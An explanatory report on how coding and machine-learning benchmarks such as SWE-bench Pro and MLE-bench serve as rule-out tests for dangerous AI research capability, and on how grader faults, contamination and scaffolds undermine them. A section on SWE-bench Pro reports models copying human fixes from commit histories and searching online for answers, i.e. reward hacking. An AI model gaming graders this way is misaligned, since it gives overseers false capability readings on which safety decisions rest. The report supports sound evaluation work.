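# Harder coding and research benchmarks as replacements for saturated rule-out tests

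## How can a coding test show that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic grader. Researchers give the tasks to an AI model and publish the percentage it solves. AI developers report these percentages in product announcements and also use them to make safety decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a written policy naming abilities so dangerous that a model with them needs stronger protection, and each company has to judge whether a new model has any of these abilities. A relevant benchmark is an easy way to check, because a low enough score counts as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A benchmark used this way is a rule-out test.

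Coding benchmarks are used to rule out dangerous levels of AI R&D capability, the ability to do or speed up the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Since 2024, models have saturated one such benchmark after another. Test makers have responded with harder ones, but models have been approaching saturation on those too. It is unclear whether harder tests can provide the reassurance that easier ones once did, and for how long.

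### Why developers watch for AI R&D capability

Coding ability is useful and harmless when a model only fixes bugs, but if AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, progress could speed up and bring other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) watches AI R&D in particular partly because acceleration there could make every other threat in the policy, from biological weapons to sabotage by AI systems, develop very quickly. OpenAI's worry is more about control. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that self-improving AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, though it also said that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today. OpenAI does claim partial automation, with its AI agents now doing three days' work for every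 one that its human researchers do, as Kahn (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*.

The policies turn this worry into capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for what it calls AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI then requires tighter security. A model reaches Critical when it can improve itself recursively, which the framework equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the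 step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. At Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

This wording dates from April 2025 and may not last. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it by August. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on an online forum, criticizes the Critical definition because the framework never explains how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from the narrow superhuman performance that models already show. The essay also points out that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biology and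 cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

Anthropic's current threshold, in version 3.4 of its policy, effective July 8, 2026, also has two routes. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automated research. For the second route, Anthropic must see or expect progress at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

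"Double" here means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate means achieving that gain in one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April after readers noted that an earlier wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. That threshold would be much easier to meet, since twice the research input does not necessarily yield twice the progress.

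Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets separate levels for accelerating and automating AI development. A model reaches the first level once Google's use of it to develop AI has resulted in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the second when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. Google recommends stricter protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) at the second level, because anyone with those weights and enough computing power could quickly build something far more capable.

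These definitions describe a model's effect on a company's research, not its test scores. Some of them, like OpenAI's lagging indicator and Google's acceleration level, are met only after the acceleration has begun, so a developer that wants to know earlier needs a proxy. OpenAI uses automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores it sets in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Coding benchmarks are candidates for such tests, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes accurate measurement of this kind as important for deployment and safety decisions under the framework.

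### The argument from a low score

The reasoning behind a rule-out test has five steps:

1. To automate AI research, a model needs some skill X, for instance the ability to change a large body of code correctly without help.
2. The test measures X, so a model with X would score at least some figure c.
3. The testers tried properly to get the model's best performance.
4. The model scored below c.
5. So the model lacks X, and therefore it cannot automate AI research.

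Google and OpenAI both write a version of this into their rules. Google accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of its capability levels, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities it would need to contribute substantially to severe harm. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes the decision. If the automated test results are below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action, or it may ask for deeper investigation.

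The argument is valid, so it can fail only if a premise is false. It is hard to dispute that AI research needs coding skill, since training experiments require working code. A test's tasks and grader determine whether it measures that skill, and graders are less reliable than they look.

A rule-out test also depends on trying properly to bring out a model's abilities, which the field calls elicitation. Much of this depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to retry. A model that can run its own code and read the error message will fix bugs that it gets wrong when it has to answer once, in plain text. OpenAI commits to testing with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, but acknowledges that any one round of testing yields only a lower bound on ability, whereas a rule-out test needs an upper bound.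 Outsiders may well work harder than Google at getting dangerous help out of a model, but Google does not expect anyone to put much more effort into machine-learning research than it does. For AI R&D, it can therefore partly address the problem by also looking at how much its own models speed up its work.

If the model scores above c, the fourth step is false and the argument fails. But the high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because automated research requires more than X. A model might be good at repairing code and still be unable to judge which experiments are worth running.

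A low score can be much more informative than a high one, as an example with invented numbers shows. A developer thinks there is a 25% chance that its new model could automate research. A model with that ability would score below c only 5% of the time, through bad luck or poor elicitation. A model without it would score below c just 20% of the time, because many models that cannot do research can code well. By Bayes' rule, a low score cuts the developer's estimate from 25% to about 8%, while a high score raises it only to about 28%. As models in general get better at coding, the informative low scores become rarer.

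In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its use

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a coding test failing. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Each task gives the model a real report of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before anyone addressed the report. The model has to write the change. The grader then runs tests that the model never sees. Some of these failed on the old code and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. The model gets credit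 only if all of them pass.

Many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct work, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. This set became SWE-bench Verified, and for a year and a half nearly every developer reported scores on it. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. It was unclear whether the models or the remaining tasks were causing the slowdown.

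OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) put much of the blame on the tasks. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description did not ask for. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that names the function anything else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy, for instance, describes one bug, but its tests cover three. The remaining 5.1% had assorted other defects.

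These figures allow a rough estimate of the test's effective ceiling, the highest score that a fully capable and honest solver could get. Faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks make about 82 bad tasks. If nobody can fairly pass those, the most that anyone can solve is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The headroom, meaning the distance from the best current score to the effective ceiling, was then 2.7 percentage points, rather than the 19.1 points between that score and 100%. A test in this state is saturated, meaning that leading models score so close to the effective ceiling that their results can't be used to distinguish between them or put a bound on their ability. The estimate is approximate because OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a lucky guess will sometimes pass. It also assumes that the 362 tasks outside the audit are sound.

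The ceiling matters more when a test is used to rule out a dangerous ability than when it is used to rank models. If a developer had set its indicative threshold at 90%, no honest solver could have reached it, and the developer would have kept clearing models however capable they became. The best models had already passed 75%, so there was almost no room left for a useful threshold. A human baseline, meaning the scores or times of skilled people on the same tasks, helps to catch this kind of fault. If good engineers working from the same descriptions all get stuck near 84%, flaws in the test probably account for the remaining 16%.

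The second fault OpenAI reported was contamination, a model's exposure during training to a test's tasks or answers. SWE-bench draws on public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI first noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had already learned about the parameter from Django's release notes, including roughly which version introduced it.

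OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns on each task to find out what they could recall. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from little more than its ID number. It is hard to say how much this inflated the published scores. For scale, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test, and the whole gain over the preceding six months was 6.0 points.

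The two faults bias a rule-out test in opposite directions. Broken graders lower a capable model's score, which makes the model look safer than it is. Contamination raises a weak model's score, which can keep the developer from ruling out a dangerous ability the model lacks, but doesn't give false reassurance. With both faults present, nobody could tell whether 80.9% was too high or too low. OpenAI had an interest in the matter because it made the benchmark and competed on it, but the examples come from public code and anyone can check them. The company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

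### Raising the difficulty

The obvious fix is a harder test. If too many models can now fix ordinary bugs for that skill to rule anything out, test makers can write tasks for a more demanding skill that automated research would also need. Current models then score low again, which restores the fourth step of the argument. This works only if today's models score far below what a capable solver could, and if that gap lasts long enough for someone to base a safety decision on it.

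Five main candidates to replace SWE-bench Verified were already available when OpenAI gave up on it. OpenAI had released three of them: MLE-bench (October 2024), a collection of machine-learning competitions; SWE-Lancer (February 2025), built from paid freelance programming jobs; and PaperBench (April 2025), in which models try to reproduce the results of research papers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, released RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research-engineering problems, in November 2024. The data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro, which keeps the format of SWE-bench but has longer tasks, in September 2025. SWE-bench Pro was the one OpenAI recommended to other developers while it built new tests of its own.

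## How long did the harder software-engineering tests, SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Pro, last?

SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Pro are the closest replacements for SWE-bench Verified. In both, a model has to do a job that a human programmer once did on a real program. Neither stayed hard for long. The best coding score on SWE-Lancer passed 80% about a year after OpenAI released it. The best score on SWE-bench Pro passed 50% in a little over two months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test less than five months after making it.

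### A million dollars of freelance work

SWE-Lancer consists of past jobs from Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,400 of them, worth $1 million in total and ranging from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. The newsletter Ben's Bites, in its summary *SWE-Lancer*, gives the exact number as 1,488. If a model's work passes, the benchmark credits it with the job's original price, though no client pays it. Results can therefore be reported as a dollar total or as a percentage of jobs passed. The two can differ a lot, because one $32,000 job adds as much to the dollar total as 640 jobs worth $50 each.

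Most of the difficulty is in the coding jobs, where the model has to write the change itself. The grader then runs end-to-end tests, which operate the finished application as a user would. Experienced engineers checked these tests three times. End-to-end tests should be less prone to the fault that spoiled the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, where the grader looked for a function with one particular name. A test that clicks a button and checks the result doesn't depend on the name of the function behind the button.

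The other jobs are managerial. The model reads several freelancers' proposals and gets credit if it picks the one the original manager picked. This is easy to grade but not very useful for ruling anything out. With four proposals, for example, a model that picks at random will be right a quarter of the time. A very capable model might also choose a different proposal that would have worked just as well and lose the money, so the effective ceiling is below 100% by an unknown amount.

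OpenAI publicly released part of the set as SWE-Lancer Diamond. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at launch, earning just over 40% of the $1 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks*. Miserendino and colleagues concluded that the leading models still could not do most of the work.

In July 2025 OpenAI changed the task set so that the jobs no longer needed an internet connection. The connection had been one of the main reasons a model's score varied from run to run. The change made the test more reliable, but scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable.

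LLM Stats, a website that collects published benchmark results, has later scores. Its *SWE-Lancer* lists three OpenAI models at 32.6% (GPT-4o), 37.3% (GPT-4.5) and 66.3% (GPT-5.1 Codex). For the public coding jobs alone, its *SWE-Lancer (IC-Diamond subset)* lists GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at 74.6% and GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, at 81.4%. The same list puts the older GPT-5 at 100%, which is almost certainly an error because its successors scored lower. The later scores are also not directly comparable with the launch result, which is a share of the money rather than of the jobs. Still, scores clearly rose, and within a year there was little room left for improvement.

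It is unclear when OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-Lancer, or whether it formally decided to. When it gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro and did not mention SWE-Lancer. One likely reason is that SWE-Lancer was no longer harder than SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 81.4% on SWE-Lancer, slightly above the 80.9% that the best model had reached on SWE-bench Verified. There also seems to be no public audit of SWE-Lancer, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 18.6 points is room for improvement and how much is due to broken tasks.

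### Longer tasks and less familiar code

Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, when the best systems already scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) expected the older test to become less informative over the next 6 to 12 months. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified five months after SWE-bench Pro's release.

The SWE-bench Pro paper criticized SWE-bench Verified partly because many of its tasks were trivial, with 161 of the 500 needing a change of only one or two lines. SWE-bench Pro excludes edits of up to about ten lines. The reference solutions to its tasks average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and a professional might need hours or days to write one. The tasks cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. No project contributes more than 100 of them, so a model can't do well just by knowing one project thoroughly.

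To find tasks, the researchers searched each project's commit history, the record of every change its programmers have saved. They looked for pairs of consecutive versions where the later one fixed a bug or added a feature. The model starts from the earlier version and is graded as in SWE-bench.

Scale added a lot of human editing. Programmers' notes on a change are often sketchy, so people rewrote them as a problem statement with a list of requirements based on what the tests check. Where necessary, they also listed the names of the functions and classes that the tests use, which should have prevented failures like the pylint one. Reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The team then ran each set of tests three times and dropped any test that did not pass consistently.

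One of the tasks comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every book. Its import tool looks up missing details about a book on Amazon and in one other database. The model has to add Google Books as a fallback for when the Amazon lookup fails or the only information available is a 13-digit ISBN. The description also specifies how to handle edge cases. For example, the tool should return nothing if Google Books has several matches for an ISBN.

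Scale divided the 1,865 tasks into three splits:

- The public split has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Anyone can download them, and nearly every published score refers to them.
- The held-out split has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Scale keeps these private, to check later whether developers have fitted their models to the public ones.
- The commercial split has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that belonged to startups. Scale publishes scores on these but not the code.

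The private code is better protected against contamination because developers cannot train on code they have never had. For the open-source portion, Scale used only projects with copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which let anyone use the code but require anyone who distributes software built on it to release that software on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reasoned that companies selling closed models would keep such code out of their training data to avoid legal trouble.

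Companies can still train on this code, so the protection depends on their caution. An anonymous commenter on the programming forum Hacker News, who claimed to have worked on this at Google, wrote that the company avoids restrictively licensed code as best it can. OpenAI had firmer evidence in February 2026, from the same kind of questioning that had exposed contamination in SWE-bench Verified. It found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but the cases were "significantly rarer and less egregious", and no model could recite a complete fix. The licenses may have helped, or the projects may just be less famous than Django.

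### From 23.3% to 80.3%

At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best score on the public tasks, 23.3%, with Claude Opus 4.1 just behind at 22.7%. OpenAI later calculated that the best score rose to 80.3% in eight months. The first scores were too low, so better models account for only part of that rise.

Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the models' failed attempts by cause. In 63% of its own failures, GPT-5 had never submitted a solution, nearly always because of trouble with its tools, so the scaffold was causing many of the failures. Scale Labs' current leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, gives models up to 250 turns and no cost limit. On it, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scores 41.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 42.7%, up from 17.6% at launch.

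GPT-5's gain of 18.5 points is about a third of the whole 57-point rise, and it came without a new model. This is the elicitation problem that weakens rule-out tests. If a developer had chosen 30% as its indicative threshold, GPT-5 would have been comfortably below it on the first measurement and well above it on the second.

New models accounted for the rest, mostly in two jumps. The first came almost at once. AI Stats, another site that collects scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 52% on November 24, 2025, and GPT-5.2 at 55.6% in December. Scores then barely moved for four months. The best model in a ranking dated April 6, 2026 (Quesma, 2026) was GPT-5.4 at 57.7%, although Blitzy, a system that wraps a more elaborate scaffold around its models, reached 66.5%.

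The second jump came that spring with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 77.8% according to LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* credits the 80.3% to Fable 5, while LLM Stats gives Fable 5 a flat 80%. The figures may differ because Fable 5 scores slightly below Mythos 5 on some tests where Fable 5's safeguards pass requests to an older model.

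Going by these dates, a developer using SWE-bench Pro as a rule-out test would have had 66 days before a model crossed an indicative threshold of 50%, and less than eight months before one crossed a threshold of 75%. A higher threshold lasts longer but is less cautious, because a model that could automate research might well score below it.

Developers measured most of these scores themselves, each with its own scaffold. To compare the models more fairly, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, gave them all a simple scaffold with only a command line. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scores 50.5% with this scaffold and 54.7% with OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The small GPT-5.4 nano improved much more with Codex, from 37.4% to 52.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with the simple scaffold, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported,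 so developers do not always find the best set-up for their own models.

A uniform scaffold makes for a fairer ranking, but a rule-out test depends on the best performance, so Anthropic's 80.3% is the relevant figure. The highest score on Scale's own public board is 61.5%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the board has no entry for Fable 5, Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

### Scores on the private code

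If models had improved mainly by memorizing public code, their scores on the commercial split should have lagged behind. Scale's results allow this check for only some models. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, compared the public and commercial boards in September 2026. The table shows the launch results alongside those of two of the leading models from Morph's comparison.

| Measured by | Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks |
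|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| September 2025 | GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% |

The best public score on Scale's leaderboards rose by 38.2 points over the year, and the best commercial score rose by 33.7. With only 276 commercial tasks, the margin of error on a single score can be as much as 6 points either way, so the 4.5-point difference could easily be chance. Because the commercial tasks use private code, the similar rise on them is good evidence that most of the improvement did not come from memorizing the public tasks.

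Some comparisons between the boards are misleading. GPT-5's 14.9% on the commercial board dates from launch, when it had trouble using its tools, while its 41.8% on the public board comes from a later, more generous set-up. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how much worse GPT-5 does on unfamiliar code. Scale tested Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.4 with the same newer scaffold on both splits, so their drops of 10.0 and 15.7 points are more reliable comparisons.

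Those drops may have occurred because the models picked up some of the public code in training, or simply because the commercial code is harder. Scale AI's launch post, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), presents the commercial results as "a measure of true generalization", but startups' code also tends to be messier and less well documented than a popular open-source project.

The held-out split could settle this, because its tasks resemble the public ones, come from the same kind of project, and are available only to Scale. A model that did much worse on them would probably have benefited from contamination on the public split. But Scale Labs keeps the held-out results off its public leaderboards, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

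### Fixes copied from the commit history

A model could also look up an answer instead of remembering it. The tasks come from projects' commit histories, and in some versions of the test the model received the project with its whole history, including the later human fix. A model with access to a command line could find that fix and copy it.

CAIS caught models doing this and searching for the corrected code online. It removed the history from its own copy of the tasks and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that more capable models might find other ways around the test. Copying a fix is a kind of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

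Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, found the same problem and removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026. It substituted DeepSWE, a test from the data company Datacurve, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The change affected Codex running GPT-5.5 the most, raising its index score from 65 to 76. This agent had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index. Whatever the cause, a developer that had relied on the 31 to rule out advanced coding ability would have been badly wrong.

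It is hard to estimate how far copying inflated the published scores. CAIS removed the history when it reproduced GPT-5.4's result in Codex and still got within 3 points of OpenAI's figure. Its result for Claude Opus 4.5 was within 0.2 points of Anthropic's. Copying therefore probably explains little of these models' scores. But CAIS's comparison covers only models from before the second jump, and a more capable model might be better at finding the answer. The similar rise on the commercial split doesn't rule out copying either, because those tasks also come from commit histories and Scale may have packaged them the same way.

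Other developers made their own repairs. The team behind Intern-S2-Preview, a scientific AI model, changed the official test environment so that agents could not raise their scores by reading answers from the commit history (*Intern-S2-Preview*, 2026). Cognition, which makes coding agents, had adopted SWE-bench Pro on OpenAI's recommendation. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes how the company read hundreds of transcripts and fixed missing software, inconsistent time limits and graders that ran out of memory, all of which lower a model's score.

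As a result, two developers reporting a score on SWE-bench Pro may not have run quite the same test. This is a problem for a leaderboard and a more serious one for a rule-out test. If a developer sets its indicative threshold using scores from models that could copy, then tests a new model that can't, the developer will clear the new model too easily.

### OpenAI's audit

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the public split. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286.

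In the first review, AI agents built on Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish real gaps in the instructions from details a competent programmer would infer from the project's conventions. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the split, to be broken.

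In the second, five experienced software engineers looked at each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the human fix before seeing any of the automated analysis. The engineers were stricter and judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. Their view of what was wrong overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of tasks were broken.

Both figures could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The filter also used traces of failed attempts, and a task that accepts incorrect solutions produces fewer of those.

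OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Two of them, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, were also the main faults in SWE-bench Verified. The third is low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. The fourth is misleading prompts, which point toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests. The Decoder gives an example of such a contradiction from Open Library, where the description specified a single space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

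Many of these faults survived a process that Scale had designed to remove them. OpenAI blamed the source material. Programmers write the tests in an open-source project to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and they have no reason to allow for other solutions. Deng and colleagues had listed among their benchmark's limitations that a correct solution might not pass the original tests.

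OpenAI retracted its February recommendation. This time it did not name a successor but asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically for testing models. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* connected the announcement with OpenAI's release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol that same week.

In China, Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) relayed another of the critics' suspicions about the timing, that OpenAI had turned against the test just after Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, overtook OpenAI on it. OpenAI chose when to publish and had an interest in the ranking. But having five engineers review each of the 286 tasks meant 1,430 reviews, which is a lot of work to organize in response to a rival's launch. Artificial Analysis had also dropped the test about three weeks earlier, for its own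 reasons.

Scale AI does not appear to have responded publicly to the audit. Its leaderboard is still running, and the page does not mention broken tasks. The introduction still gives the top score as about 23%, though the first score in the table below it is 61.5%.

### A score above the ceiling

The best reported score, 80.3% or 587 of the 731 tasks, is higher than would be possible if nobody could pass the tasks judged broken in the audit. The maximum would then be 531 tasks (72.6%) by the agents' count, or 482 (65.9%) by the engineers' count. At least 56 of the model's passes must therefore be on tasks that the agents judged broken, or at least 105 on tasks that the engineers did, and more if the model failed any sound tasks.

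Part of the explanation is that low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, while strict tests and underspecified or misleading prompts make it harder for a capable solver. The agents found low coverage to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69 tasks). If those tasks count as passable, the effective ceiling rises to about 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers'. The two reviews therefore disagreed mostly about how many tasks are too easy, and nearly agreed on how many are unfairly hard.

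That leaves between 26 and 36 passes unexplained. Some may be due to luck or good judgment. For example, if a test requires a certain function name, a model that follows the project's conventions may choose the same one. Others may come from memory of the original code or from the commit history. OpenAI's figures do not show how much each contributed.

By the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks and 482 sound ones, the 80.3% score is consistent with a success rate anywhere from 70% to 100% on the sound tasks. If the model passed all the broken tasks, it solved only 338 of the sound ones, or 70%. If it passed just 105 of the broken tasks, it solved every sound one. SWE-bench Pro could therefore still have plenty of headroom, or none.

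As with SWE-bench Verified, faults that make tasks harder are dangerous in a rule-out test, while low-coverage tests mostly cause false alarms. The two kinds of fault do not reliably cancel out, because their effects on a score depend on the model. A model that writes careful, unconventional solutions will lose more to strict tests, and a model that often leaves work half finished will gain more from low-coverage tests.

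Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on the tasks that remain after an audit removes the flawed ones. For SWE-bench Pro, those could be the 482 tasks that the engineers did not judge broken. A fully capable solver should be able to score close to 100% on them, and Fable 5's score on them would replace the range of 70% to 100% with a single number.

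## Did machine-learning competitions, collected in MLE-bench, leave more room?

SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Pro test whether a model can write ordinary software. AI research also involves training models, and MLE-bench tests that skill with old competitions from the website Kaggle. It lasted longer than the software tests. OpenAI released it in October 2024, and nearly 14 months passed before an entry on its leaderboard won medals in half the competitions. On SWE-bench Pro, a model exceeded 50% in 66 days. But much of the improvement on MLE-bench came from better scaffolds, so a low score could easily result from a weak scaffold rather than a weak model.

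### Seventy-five old competitions

On Kaggle, an organization posts a dataset and a prediction problem, and teams compete to train the most accurate model. To build *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 finished competitions. They left out the ones that Kaggle vets less strictly, screened the remaining 586 by hand for relevance to modern machine learning, and kept 75, whose original prizes totaled $1.9 million. One of the 75 is about how mRNA vaccines degrade, and another is about finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

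The agent, a model plus its scaffold, receives the competition's description and data and has 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. It works on a computer with one A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory. It can check its file's format as often as it likes, but it doesn't see its score. The predictions must come from a model the agent has trained, not from answers it remembers, and it may not look up solutions. The researchers disqualify code that is more than 60% similar to any of the top 50 public programs for that competition.

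Kaggle often keeps its test data secret after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set, usually by setting aside 10% of the public training data. They compared the agent's score with the final human ranking and awarded bronze, silver and gold medals by Kaggle's rules, which set cut-offs based on the number of teams. With 90 teams, 36th place is enough for a bronze. With 1,000 teams, a bronze requires finishing in the top 100 and a gold in the top 12. The headline score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal, normally averaged over three runs.

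The competitions fall into three groups, according to how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting the time to train models:

- Low: 22 competitions that would take less than 2 hours
- Medium: 38 competitions that would take 2 to 10 hours
- High: 15 competitions that would take more than 10 hours

One run of the full test takes 1,800 GPU hours, so many researchers use only the Low group, known as MLE-bench Lite. The groups don't perfectly match how hard it is to win a medal. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-4o won medals in about 8% of its attempts at the High competitions but 3% at the Medium ones.

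### What a medal is worth

A medal in MLE-bench is not equivalent to one won on Kaggle. It is easier to win in some ways, because agents can use methods that did not exist when the competition took place, and MLE-bench awards medals even for competitions where Kaggle gave none. But human teams often had weeks or months, and could typically make up to five submissions a day to a public leaderboard that showed their scores. The new test sets and rewritten grading code could shift results in either direction. Chan and colleagues gave most of these caveats when they compared the average of seven gold medals per run won by OpenAI's o1-preview with the five that are enough to make a person a Kaggle Grandmaster.

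The human rankings are still a useful baseline because they show that someone once reached each cut-off, but not how many medals a skilled person could win in 24 hours on one A10, so the effective ceiling is unknown. Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 competitions, even without the 24-hour limit.

Contamination is a worry because winners often publish their methods. Chan and colleagues checked GPT-4o for it in two ways. First, they measured how well the model predicted the text of each competition's page and its most popular discussion posts, and found that it did no better on competitions whose text it predicted better. Then they rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognize, and the medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. Newer models may have memorized more, but in a rule-out test the inflated scores would only cause false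 alarms.

Each task also comes with a clear problem statement, clean data and a fixed measure of success, whereas an AI researcher often has to work out all three. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do research, but a model that cannot train a good predictor on clean data will probably struggle with messier problems too.

### From 17% to 76%

The best result at launch was 16.9%, by o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions. Chan and colleagues warned that progress might be as fast as on SWE-bench. The table shows some later entries on OpenAI's public leaderboard as of April 2026. The leaderboard's figure for o1-preview differs slightly from the paper's.

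| Date | Scaffold and model | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 55.0% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 31.6% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 36.8% | 33.3% | 43.6% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 75.8% | 50.9% | 42.2% | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
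| February 2026 | Disarray, four models | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% |

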